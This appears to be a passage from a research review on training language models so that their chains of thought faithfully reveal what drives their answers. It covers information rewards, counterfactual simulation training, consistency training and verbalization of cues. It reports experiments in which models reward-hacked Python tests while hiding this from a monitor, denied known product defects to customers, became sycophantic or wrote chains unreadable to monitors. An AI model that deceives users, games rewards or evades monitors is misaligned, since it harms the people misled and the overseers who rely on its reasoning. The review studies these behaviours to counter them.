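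A judge model's ratings of the chains are better evidence. It rated how much of the reasoning behind the output each chain contained, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average on Python rose from 0.81 with the task reward alone to 2.60 with the information reward included, and on Lean from 0.98 to 2.47. Even this measure can miss concealment. On mathematics, chains trained with only the task and monitor rewards scored 3.27, although that model cheated 97% of the time while almost always evading detection by the monitor.

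The reward also needs careful scaling. The team multiplies the estimate by one constant and caps it at another. When the cap was too high, a 3-billion-parameter model collapsed into very simple chains and outputs that often contained no usable code, because these also scored well. In some mathematics runs the average estimate was negative, which true mutual information cannot be. The team divides each estimate by the length of the output and samples at a raised temperature, which may explain this. It is safer to use the estimates to compare runs than to treat them as measurements in nats.

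### Copying, gaming and unreadable chains

The obvious way for a model to make its output predictable is to write it in the reasoning chain first. On Python, the chains never contained the complete output. On mathematics they often did, but no more often than when the model was rewarded for correctness. On Lean, 53% of chains contained the complete output after training with the information reward, compared with none after training for correctness.

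The team regards the Lean copies as drafts because the model sometimes revised them before answering. Deleting the copied text changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 points on any task. That is reassuring for Python and mathematics, but less so for Lean, where the monitor was right only about half the time before the deletion. A draft also shows what the model will write without explaining why.

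The team then told a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, how the reward worked, and trained it on GPQA. With an ordinary prompt, 4% of chains contained the answer at least twice. The share was 55% when the prompt explained that predictable answers would earn a higher reward, and 26% when it described the formula and how to exploit it. A judge model found deliberate gaming in about 1% of responses. The estimated information was 0.051 with the ordinary prompt and 0.064 and 0.058 with the other two, which the team did not consider a meaningful difference. The formula compares each chain with the others, so repeating the answer gains little when the other chains lead to the same one.

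An experiment on simple equations gave a more worrying result. A 3-billion-parameter model had to answer correctly while making the monitor predict a wrong answer. With no information reward, it left steps out of its chain and solved about 60% of the problems. The team added the reward in five runs. In one, the model stopped misleading the monitor, wrote out its steps and solved almost everything. In three, its chains were a compromise, for instance containing mistakes that it ignored when it answered. In the last, its chains became unreadable to the monitor, yet the estimated information was the highest of any run.

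That model could no longer solve the equations, so it had not learned to reason in a private code. But the reward had still favoured its chains, because they only had to be informative to the model itself. The team suggests computing the probabilities with another model, such as the monitor, because an unreadable chain would not be informative to it. The second model would then be an external verifier.

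### Training on information alone

The task and monitor rewards in these experiments came from outside the model. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, removed them and used the information reward in a separate stage after other training. This stage needed prompts, the model's own samples and a copy of the model frozen before the stage began. It used no labels, answer checker or monitor, although the Python version kept a reward for separating the chain from the code.

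The reward rᵢ is the earlier estimate divided by the output's length, and the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \text{LowerTail}_{0.75}(r_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\chi^2}\big(p_\theta(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p_0(A \mid P, C)\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where p_θ is the model in training and p₀ is the frozen copy.

"LowerTail" means that training concentrates on the least informative chains. Within each group, the program caps rewards at the 75th percentile, so the model gains nothing by improving the most informative quarter further. A monitor is most likely to fail on the worst chains, which an average can hide. When Anwar and colleagues maximised the average instead, a judge model rated both the average chain and the worst chains lower in every comparison, though often only slightly.

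The constraint limits how far training can change what a given chain leads to. It uses the chi-squared divergence, which for two distributions p and q is

$$D_{\chi^2}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_A \frac{(p(A) - q(A))^2}{q(A)}.$$

Suppose that after reading a chain that describes a general algorithm, the frozen copy writes a general program 90% of the time and a lookup table 10% of the time. If the trained model changes this to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.01/0.9 + 0.01/0.1, or about 0.11. If the trained model instead writes a lookup table 90% of the time and a general program 10% of the time, the divergence is about 7.1. The main experiments used budgets (ε) from 0.4 to 1.

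This limit discourages a private code because a code requires old words to take on new meanings. A model that began using the description of a general algorithm to signal a lookup table would quickly exceed the limit. Limiting only the overall mix of outputs would not prevent this, since the model could produce the same number of lookup tables but change which chains lead to them. The training program also applies the information reward only to the chain's tokens and the limit only to the output's tokens, a split similar to the one in CoT Gradient.

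The limit preserves the link between a chain and the output the frozen copy would produce after it, which may not be the output a reader would expect. If the copy already cheats after innocent-looking reasoning, the limit preserves that behavior too. This matters in the recovery experiments, where the frozen copy was itself a damaged model.

### Three recovery experiments

Anwar and colleagues first tried to repair reasoning that training had shortened. They trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps with a reward for brief responses, then applied their method. A judge model scored each reasoning chain from 0 to 4 for completeness and legibility. The table gives the median length in tokens and the average score, and the recovery results use ε = 1. AIME is a mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

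| Test | Original | After 100 steps of shortening | After 200 steps | After 200 steps and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 881 (3.79) | 367 (3.62) | 261 (3.48) | 384 (3.66) |
| MMLU-Pro | 258 (3.96) | 115 (3.91) | 89 (3.87) | 119 (3.91) |
| AIME | 2,646 (3.87) | 1,583 (3.73) | 1,255 (3.63) | 1,637 (3.69) |

On GPQA-Diamond, the method regained 56% of the lost score while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. The figures were 42% and 82% for MMLU-Pro, and 24% and 73% for AIME. However, stopping the shortening after only 100 steps would have achieved about as much. The recovered model's chains are about as long as those of the model at that point, and its average scores are slightly higher on GPQA-Diamond, the same on MMLU-Pro and slightly lower on AIME. Its one clear advantage is on the worst chain for each GPQA-Diamond question, which scored 3.44 on average, compared with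 3.34 for the earlier model.

The second experiment is more impressive. It started from a Qwen model that had learned to cheat on Python exercises and hide the cheating from a monitor.

| Model | Cheats (%) | Solves (%) | Cheats caught (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recovery | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Information reward without the limit | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Information reward with the limit | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

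The model cheated least without the limit, but most of the programs it wrote failed. With the limit, it solved more than four times as many exercises as before. The monitor still raised few false alarms, but it missed most of the remaining cheats.

The result depends on the budget. At ε = 0.5 instead of 0.4, the model solved 30% of exercises and false alarms rose to 15%, with large differences between runs. Anwar and colleagues chose 0.4 before the final test, based on how many cheats the monitor caught during training and how many false alarms it raised. So although the reward didn't use the monitor or the hidden tests, the choice of ε did.

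In the third experiment, GPT-OSS-120B answered customers' questions about defects in a fictional company's products. Training on invented documents had taught the model to conceal the defects. After it trained on further documents describing a monitor that read its reasoning, that reasoning became less open about the concealment. In one case, the model had an internal report of a privacy leak, reasoned that no public notice existed, and told the customer there was no leak. After recovery, it cited the internal report and answered "yes".

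Across prompts that contained a defect, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% and admissions rose from 17.3% to 74.6%. The monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. Denials had been as low as 14.1% after 500 of the 700 training steps, and the final figure varied a lot between runs. Without the limit, the model stopped denying defects altogether. The limit seems to have held back the recovery, perhaps because it kept the model close to a dishonest starting point.

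### Does the model disclose its strategy or change it?

A chain can become more informative in two ways. In *revelation*, the model behaves as before, but its chain now describes that behaviour. In *replacement*, the model switches to a different behaviour that comes with a more informative chain. For example, a model that used to write a lookup table without mentioning it in the chain might start mentioning it, which is revelation, or it might describe a general algorithm and then write one, which is replacement.

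The objective favours neither ordinary problem-solving nor openly described cheating. For a yes-or-no output, the information would be highest if the model cheated half the time and its chain always showed whether it had cheated, so the formula doesn't reward solving problems without cheating. Which behaviour training produces depends on what the starting model can already do. In the Python experiment, earlier training had punished openly described cheating. Anwar and colleagues suspect that this made open cheating hard to reach, while ordinary problem-solving remained available.

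They tested this by swapping chains between models. The cheating model solved 12% of exercises with its own chains and 47.6% with chains from the recovered model. The recovered model solved 48.2% with those same chains. Nearly all the improvement came from writing different chains, which the cheating model could already follow. This is strong evidence of replacement and of the code's dependence on the chain.

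Evidence of revelation is harder to find, because the share of cheats that a monitor catches can also rise when hidden cheats disappear. The number of detected cheats helps to distinguish these two explanations. On Python, the monitor caught cheating in about 1% of all responses before recovery and about 10% afterwards, so some cheating became more visible. In the customer-support experiment, multiplying the average rates gives detected denials in about 22% of responses before and 23% after, while undetected denials fell from about 34% to 2%. Replacement alone could explain those figures, although some hidden denials may have become open while other denials disappeared.

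A model that stops cheating is safer than one that cheats openly, but stopping is weaker evidence of faithfulness because it does not show that the model would disclose a shortcut it kept using.

### Effects on undamaged models

Anwar and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of harmful requests, without damaging it first. Two monitors read part of each chain and predicted whether the rest of the response would be safe. Their balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight, rose by 3 to 11 points on every set. On HarmBench, one monitor improved from 60.5% to 70.2%. A probe of the model's activations improved by 3 to 9 points and remained the best predictor. Unsafe responses became less common on two sets and slightly more common on the third, rising from 21.9% to 22.8%. The training used neither the monitors nor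 the probe.

Another test was for consequential passages, which are stretches of the chain of thought that shift the probability of the model's eventual answer by more than 10 percentage points. This measure comes from another study. GPT-OSS-20B judged ethical dilemmas, with and without a cue that favoured answer B, and GPT-OSS-120B answered GPQA-Diamond questions.

| Test | Chains with a consequential passage (%) | Passages that were consequential (%) | Sentences per chain |
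|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, no cue | 15.0 → 18.0 | 7.3 → 4.3 | 33 → 61 |
| Dilemmas, with cue | 24.0 → 32.0 | 8.6 → 5.9 | 35 → 78 |
| GPQA-Diamond, original model | 41.9 → 45.5 | 29.0 → 27.7 | 71 → 115 |
| GPQA-Diamond, shortened chains | 37.4 → 41.9 | 26.4 → 30.7 | 24 → 35 |

After training, more chains contained at least one passage that affected the answer. But the chains also grew longer, which gave each one more chances to contain such a passage. The share of text that affected the answer rose only in the model with shortened chains. On the dilemmas, a reader would have to read about twice as much text, and more of it would make no difference to the answer. Anwar and colleagues chose the model from step 50 after seeing the chains grow even longer with further training. By step 100, the chains averaged 109 sentences without the cue and 135 with it.

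Before training, the model gave answer B in 29% of responses with the cue and 18% without it. After training, it did so in 30% with the cue and 25% without it. The cue's effect therefore shrank from 11 percentage points to 5, but with only 100 dilemmas, this change could be due to chance. The test measured whether the reasoning changed the answer, not whether the reasoning mentioned the cue.

Anwar and colleagues deliberately damaged the models in the recovery experiments, and they caution that the gains may not extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents. They do not know whether the gains would survive further training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor, or whether the gains are compatible with concise reasoning. They accept that no training objective can guarantee that a model will not learn to conceal its reasoning selectively. As a partial check, they asked models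 to follow restrictions on how to write their chains. Adjusted for length, compliance was 6.1% in the model with shortened chains and between 6.0% and 7.0% after recovery, so the training did not noticeably increase the model's control over its chain.

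## Rewarding reasoning that predicts answers to changed questions

The information reward can favour a chain that argues for the Hohokam without mentioning the professor who suggested them. The omission shows up when someone deletes the professor's opinion from the question. The model then goes back to answering Mississippian, which a reader of the chain would not expect. A chain that gives the model's real reasons should help a reader predict the model's answer in cases like this. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to changed questions.

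### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned this test into a training method. Below, P is the original question, P′ is the changed one and A′ is the model's answer to P′. Each question has two answer options. The method has five steps, and each round of training repeats steps 2 to 5.

1. **Make pairs of questions.** In cue-based pairs, P contains a cue and P′ is the same question without it. Hase and Potts used six cues for training and kept six others for testing. In general pairs, a language model writes P′, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance.
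2. **Run the model on both questions.** It writes one chain for each cue-based P and 16 for each general P.
3. **Score the chains.** A simulator g predicts A′ once with the chain and once without it:

$$F_{\text{with}} = \mathbf{1}[g(P, C, A, P') = A'], \qquad F_{\text{without}} = \mathbf{1}[g(P, A, P') = A'].$$

The symbol **1**[...] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A chain counts as faithful if F_with is 1.

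4. **Rewrite the failures.** An untrained copy of the model rewrites each unfaithful chain, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. For cue-based pairs, its instructions are to state outright that the cue influenced the answer.
5. **Train on the results.** With C_f and A_f for a faithful chain and its answer, and C_u and A_u for an unfaithful pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -R \log p(C_f, A_f \mid P) \;-\; 0.4\,R \log\big(1 - p(C_u, A_u \mid P) + \epsilon\big).$$

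The first term makes faithful chains more probable and the second makes unfaithful ones less probable. The constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. The weight R is 5 when the chain changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

In the temple-mound case, a chain that only asserts that the Hohokam had the mounds would fail, because it would lead the simulator to predict "Hohokam" for the question without the cue. A rewritten chain that reaches "Mississippian" and then defers to the professor would pass.

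The second term of the loss may have little effect. If p is the probability of an entire chain, both p and the term are close to zero for any chain of ordinary length. That would be consistent with Hase and Potts's finding that varying the term's coefficient from 0.1 to 1 made little difference.

### Large gains on cues, small gains elsewhere

For cue-based pairs, the score is the geometric mean of two rates: how often a monitor detects that a cue changed the answer, and how often it correctly finds that the cue had no influence. Training GPT-OSS-120B raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions, and by about 35 on MMLU. A monitor that saw only the answers did no better than before, so the improvement came from the chains of thought. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the detection rate reportedly rose from 12% to 87%, with under 3%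 false alarms. Those rates would imply a gain of at least 57 points, but the largest reported gain is 48, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

The table shows how far the training carried over. MedQA consists of medical board questions, and ETHICS asks for moral judgements.

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, trained on MMLU | MMLU | 51 | 79 |
| | ARC (school science) | 55 | 90 |
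| | ETHICS | 36 | 64 |
| | MedQA | 25 | 72 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU, unfamiliar cues | 35 | 61 |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, unfamiliar cues | 35 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, cues for an answer | 34 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, cues against an answer | 53 | 57 |

Larger models gained more from training, though their chains were not more informative to begin with. However, Qwen3-235B did not clearly beat the 30-billion-parameter version. Accuracy on the questions themselves usually changed by only a point or two.

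The training clearly failed on cues that argue against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts trained the model directly on these cues. It learned the training examples perfectly but barely improved on new questions with the same cues. They compare this to older findings that language models handle negation badly.

On general pairs, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and the chains contributed less than that. Reading the chain had given the simulator a 1.5-point advantage on both SNLI and one part of ETHICS, which grew to 2.4 points on SNLI and 3 on the ETHICS part. On two other sets, the model's answers became easier to predict but its chains added nothing further, and on MMLU the simulator became slightly less accurate. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) cite the contrast between gains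 of 35 and 2 points as evidence that tests with planted hints overstate how well such methods work in general.

Another experiment suggests why the general gains are small. Hase and Potts moved the cue from P to P′, so the model had to guess which cue was coming and describe in its chain how it would respond. The chain might discuss a code comment when the changed question cited a professor, which did not help the simulator. A chain of reasonable length cannot cover every way a question might change.

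The method outperformed the alternatives tested. It raised Qwen3-235B's score by 36 points, while describing the test in the prompt raised it by 11. It raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 27 points, compared with 5 for verbalization fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chains rewritten to admit a cue's influence. Reinforcement learning against the same simulator, without rewriting, took more than ten hours to reach a score that rewriting reached in two. Its score on unfamiliar cues levelled off at about 67, compared with 81 for rewriting, and it lengthened the average chain from 137 words to 187.

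### Does the new chain describe the old process?

In one published example, the question is how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. A comment marks the wrong option, "four times as much", as correct. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B simply declared that option correct. After training, it calculated that the pull would double and wrote that the comment "seems wrong physically", but still gave the marked answer.

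The second chain is far more useful to a monitor, but it may not be a more accurate account of what the model did before training. The untrained model may have copied the marked option without ever working out the right one. Training may have taught it a new procedure, solving the problem and then openly deferring, in which case training replaced the original process rather than revealing it. If the trained model really does solve the problem first, the chain is faithful to the new process. The simulator's score can't show whether it does, because a stock admission of deferring, attached to the right alternative answer, would earn the same score.

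### Could the model be its own simulator?

Much of this method relies on the model being trained. The simulator has to predict that model's answers, right or wrong, and an untrained copy of the model rewrites the chains. But the simulator reads those chains and decides which ones count as faithful. In Hase and Potts's experiments, it is an external verifier because it is always a different model from the one in training, either from the Qwen3 family or from DeepSeek.

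Using the model as its own simulator would remove the verifier, but probably also most of the training signal. The simulator sees the changed question, so a copy of the model could ignore the chain, answer the question itself and usually predict the model's answer. F_with and F_without would then both be 1, and nearly every chain would count as faithful. Hase and Potts guard against a version of this problem by keeping only general pairs on which the model and the simulator disagree about the right answer, but with a self-simulator there would be few such pairs. Some signal might remain if the self-simulator answered immediately, as their simulators do, because it would sometimes miss answers that the model reaches only after reasoning.

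A self-simulator might also be able to read a private code. In the equation experiment by Anwar's team, the monitor could not read the chains that carried the most information for the model. Using a simulator from another model family makes unreadable chains less likely, which is a benefit of outside help.

### Self-consistency as a general objective

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as one case of self-consistency. Ordinary training scores each response separately. They propose also scoring sets of responses to related prompts:

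$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{J}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(P_1, \dots, P_n, A_1, \dots, A_n)\big].$$

Here J is an ordinary training objective, φ is higher when the responses are consistent with each other, and λ is the weight on φ. For sycophancy, P₁ and P₂ could be the same question with different opinions from the user. Then φ is 0 if the two answers agree and −1 if they differ, so it can be computed without knowing the right answer.

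For a chain of thought, they define

$$\phi_{\text{CoT}} = \mathbf{1}[\,C \text{ explains the difference between the model's behaviour on } P \text{ and } P'\,] - 1.$$

They build P′ by changing whatever the chain presented as decisive. For example, if the chain gives the professor as the reason for the answer, P′ leaves the professor out, and the answer should change.

This choice of P′ has a serious gap. If the chain never mentions the professor, nothing in it prompts anyone to remove the professor, so the omission goes untested. The formula may therefore never penalise a chain for omitting a real cause, although it can penalise one for naming a false cause. Counterfactual Simulation Training does better here because the researchers choose the changes without consulting the chain. This is another kind of outside help, since someone has to suspect a cue before they can test for it.

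Someone or something also has to decide whether C explains the difference. Pres and colleagues suggest using language models as judges. To the objection that their method only moves the difficulty into defining φ, they reply that checking whether two responses are consistent is easier than producing consistent ones. This is plausible for single-letter responses but less so for an open-ended chain of thought, where most of the problem is deciding what the text implies about a new case.

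They concede more to the other practical objections. A model could satisfy φ by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they propose also rewarding helpfulness or keeping the model close to its starting point. Consistency could also make a model rigid on tasks where it should adapt to context, and they leave open how serious this problem would be. Another objection is that hand-designed structure has usually worked less well than larger models and more data. They reply that their constraints apply to the model's behaviour and don't change its architecture.

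A deeper objection is that a model trained to describe itself consistently may develop a stable representation of what it is and how people train and test it, which it could use to anticipate oversight. Pres and colleagues reply that a model trained to explain its behaviour might simply report an intention to deceive. Their reply assumes that the training has already worked in the case where the model has most reason to resist it. They also call for continued tests of deception and situational awareness.

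### Changing the behaviour to fit the explanation

When a model's explanation and behaviour disagree, training can make them consistent by changing the explanation, which Pres and colleagues call *self-description*, or the behaviour, which they call *self-alignment*. They expect each to help the other. Self-alignment is often welcome, for example when a model that claims to have ignored the professor learns to do so. But φ alone does not determine whether the explanation or the behaviour changes, or whether the result is any better. A model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong if it answers Hohokam with and without the professor and gives the same bad argument each time.

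Hase and Potts faced this problem when they chose R, the weight on helpful chains. A chain can usually help the simulator only when the cue has changed the answer, because the simulator seldom expects that change without reading the chain. Extra weight on helpful chains therefore rewards the model both for being influenced by a cue and for admitting it. Weights above 5 could make the model follow cues more often, and lower weights could make it follow them less, so they settled on 5, which kept the rate of following cues roughly constant in large enough models.

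In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested how consistency training affects bad behaviour. They gave open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Some kinds retrain a model on its own most confident answers or its own revised drafts. Others train it to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue.

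Two of the seven methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs, but all seven increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs. In the sycophancy test, a user proposes a wrong greatest common divisor, such as 8 for 48 and 18, and the model confirms it.

Africa and Mani also studied methods that sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. They proved that this selection makes misalignment worse if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, and reduces it if they are less likely to be. The harm grows with the number of samples. Retraining a model on its own outputs, with no selection, explained much of the drop in brittle faults such as reward hacking, and selection was not the main cause of the improvements. Selection and revision contributed to the rise in sycophancy.

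None of the seven methods trains a model to explain itself, so this is evidence about consistency in general. It is still a reason not to assume that a self-consistent model will produce good outputs.

### Rewarding the mention of what mattered

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, replaced the simulator with a word search. They insert a word or a user's opinion into a question and record whether the answer changes. In one illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose between a helpful motive and a selfish one. If adding "secretly" changes the choice, the explanation should mention that word. The reward is

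$$r = \mathbf{1}[M = I],$$

where I is 1 if the insertion changed the answer, and M is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion. GRPO then trains the model on this reward. Half the examples have an insertion that mattered, so a model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, earns only 0.5 on average.

The main measure is the correlation between M and I. For inserted words, it rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The figures for user opinions are less certain, because the paper reports the same scores for two different kinds of training. Training on one kind of insertion improved the correlation only weakly on the other. Llama reached 0.18 on user opinions after training on single words, but training on user opinions had no such effect on single words, and the result was not replicated with Qwen.

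The second kind of training taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed their answer. They learned this about as well, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.55 for inserted words. When asked for an explanation, they still tended to leave out the influential word, which suggests that detecting an influence and disclosing it are separate skills.

The word search is technically an external verifier, since it checks the explanation, but it is about the simplest one possible. It only matches words, so it can miss a paraphrase. A language model also helped choose natural-sounding insertions before training began.

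Two features limit what the result implies about chains of thought. First, the model writes its explanation after the answer, so even a perfect score would not show that the model needed the reasoning to reach its answer. Second, Cheah and colleagues computed I only once, from the original model, so if training changed which words influenced the model, the reward would still favour explanations of its old behaviour. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the trained model's decisions drifting towards the old labels, which would be another case of behaviour changing to fit the explanation.

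### Can explanations keep up with behaviour?

Old labels may matter less than this suggests. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" The labels came from the original model throughout. With q for the question, e for the labelled explanation and p₀ for the original model, the loss is

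$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(e \mid q) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(A \mid P)\,\|\,p_\theta(A \mid P)\big).$$

The second term keeps the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones. Its behaviour still drifted somewhat, so the team could check whether its explanations fitted the old behaviour or the new. Where the two conflicted, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. The model had received no labels for the new behaviour. Without the second term, behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the original model better.

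The labels did not have to be perfect. When the team regenerated them during training and deliberately made some wrong, the effect persisted as long as about 70% matched the model's current behaviour. It also persisted when all the labels came from Llama-3.1-8B, whose labels matched Qwen's on only 53% of examples, although the accuracy of Qwen's explanations of its own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%.

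In another experiment, the model learned new answers to nonsense questions while training on explanations for ordinary ones. It then correctly explained its behaviour on the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time, although it had not trained on any explanations for them.

Guo and colleagues also copied the model's internal activations from one prompt into another and recorded how the answer and the explanation shifted. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the second term. This suggests that the model produces its answer and its explanation partly from the same internal states, as one would want if the explanation is to be faithful.

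The method needs no judge or simulator for hints and moral judgements, because the labels come directly from running the model with and without the cue. For refusals, a judge model decides whether each response refuses or complies, but it doesn't rate the explanation. The method covers only one kind of cue at a time, and the model answers a fixed question about itself without writing a chain of thought. Guo and colleagues also report that varying the learning rate gave evidence against their idea that agreement with the labels alone explains the effect.

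### Do models know themselves better than others do?

These methods would have an advantage if a model had *privileged access*, meaning it could use information about itself that no outside observer has. A trained self-report could then reveal influences that a simulator would miss. Without privileged access, the model has learned only facts about its own behaviour, which another model could learn just as well.

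Binder and colleagues introduced the usual test in 2024. It trains two models on the same data about one of them, then compares how accurately each predicts that model's outputs. According to Hase and Potts, Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own outputs more accurately than another model could. Karvonen and colleagues add that this advantage did not extend to questions with hints.

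Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did find it there. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if the hint were removed from the question.

| Model making the prediction | Whole prediction correct (%) | Whether the answer changes (F1) | What the answer becomes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
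| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 44.4 | 35.3 |

F1 is an accuracy score that gives the "changes" and "does not change" cases equal weight. The large gap between the trained models may have a simple cause. To predict what Qwen would answer without the hint, Qwen can answer the question as it normally would, while Llama has to learn Qwen's habits. This gives Qwen a form of privileged access, but not insight into why the hint worked.

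Another of their experiments suggests that a model's similarity to the target matters more than whether it is the target. Models had to describe what individual internal features of the target, Llama-3.1-8B, respond to. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. In all these experiments the target was a fixed copy, so even the "self-explaining" model was describing an earlier version of itself.

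Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged access with the same two 8-billion-parameter models on more varied material. An investigator model searched responses to real users' prompts for odd behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The trained model saw its own transcript and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change its behaviour, answering yes or no.

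Training helped considerably, including on hint questions not in the training data. But Llama trained on data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same held in reverse. The trained models also did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without special training.

The difference in tasks could explain the disagreement with Li, Guo and colleagues. A model can reproduce a one-letter answer to a slightly shorter question, but it is much harder to work out internally how often some feature would appear across 30 long responses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports another negative result, from Song and colleagues, who found that models predict their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predict other models'.

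Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to give open-ended explanations, which are closer to what a reader wants from a chain of thought because they can name a cause nobody had thought to ask about. On hint questions, the share of answers correctly attributed to the hint rose from 59% to 68% for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model but did not improve for the 8-billion-parameter one. On the more varied material, the trained explanations helped weak simulators predict the models' behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong.

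## Training with judges, probes and monitors

Developers who accept an external verifier can train a model directly to disclose what drove its answers. A judge model checks whether each chain of thought does this, and developers use its judgments to choose which chains the model learns from. This approach is a useful comparison for methods that don't use a judge. However, it may change what the model writes without changing what it does, a risk those methods mostly avoid.

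### Teaching a model to admit a cue

Verbalization fine-tuning, which Hase and Potts used as a comparison, aims to make reward hacking visible rather than rarer. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) expected developers to miss some flaws in any reward, so they wanted models to admit exploiting those flaws.

Llama 3.1 8B answered MMLU questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. If the cue changed the answer and a judge model found that the reasoning did not acknowledge this, Claude 4 Sonnet edited the original reasoning, which Llama had written without the cue. On a question about a state law against buying from companies that do business with Cuba, the original reasoning rejected option B and chose C. The edited version keeps much of that reasoning, adds that an earlier indication pointed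 to B, and answers B. If the cue did not change the answer, the training example paired the cued question with the original reasoning. Llama then learned to imitate these examples, which used only two kinds of cue.

Next came reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} \mathbf{1}[A = A_{\text{cue}}] & \text{if } P \text{ contains a cue} \\ \mathbf{1}[A = A^{+}] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

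Here A_cue is the wrong answer that the cue points to. Nine in ten prompts contained a cue, and nothing in the reward depended on the chain. The main measure is the share of all responses that follow the cue without admitting it:

$$\text{undetected} = \text{cue influence rate} \times (1 - \text{verbalization rate}).$$

The table gives averages over the five cues left out of fine-tuning. "Consistency training" teaches the model to reason as if the cue were absent.

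| Training before reinforcement learning | Verbalization before (%) | After (%) | Undetected before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 11 | 9 | 88 |
| Consistency training | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 99 |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43 | 94 | 6 | 6 |

After reinforcement learning, all three models followed the cues at least 99% of the time, so the differences in the last column come from disclosure alone. Verbalization more than doubled in the fine-tuned model even though the reward did not depend on it. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model that can already reach the cued answer by discussing the cue learns the hack more easily that way. Consistency training worked better at first, but the reward directly opposed it, and reinforcement learning undid its effect.

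In a further test, the team left three cues out of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model still followed them 72% of the time. Undetected hacks made up 15% of its responses, compared with 63% for the model with no prior training. So disclosure carried over to new cues, though these were fairly similar to the old ones. In Hase and Potts's comparison, the method helped GPT-OSS-120B much less.

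The 94% figure needs careful interpretation because every cue in the environment worked, so a stock phrase admitting influence would always have been accurate. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model rarely attributed its answer to a cue that had not affected it. By the end, it reported a cue's influence almost every time. The admissions also became less informative. Early ones often named both the cued answer and the one the reasoning supported, while later ones tended to resemble "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C."

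Turpin and colleagues also warn that the method could backfire on hacks that need written reasoning, because a model that has learned to discuss hacks might discover some it would otherwise have missed.

### Disclosing other kinds of influence

Fu and colleagues extended this kind of training beyond answer cues. They built pairs of prompts that were identical except that one added a relevant fact (such as a medical finding), a suggested answer, pressure to underperform, or an incentive to misrepresent something. They then trained models in three separate ways.

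The first is the imitation method, in which a frozen copy of the model writes chains with private instructions to describe the addition's role. The second is reinforcement learning with a larger Qwen model as the judge. The judge reads the answer alone and decides whether it does what the addition was meant to bring about. In a separate call, it reads the chain alone and decides whether the chain cites the addition as a reason and commits to that outcome. The reward combines the two verdicts:

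| | Chain cites the addition and commits | Chain does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer has the intended effect | +4 | −2 |
| Answer does not | −2 | 0 |

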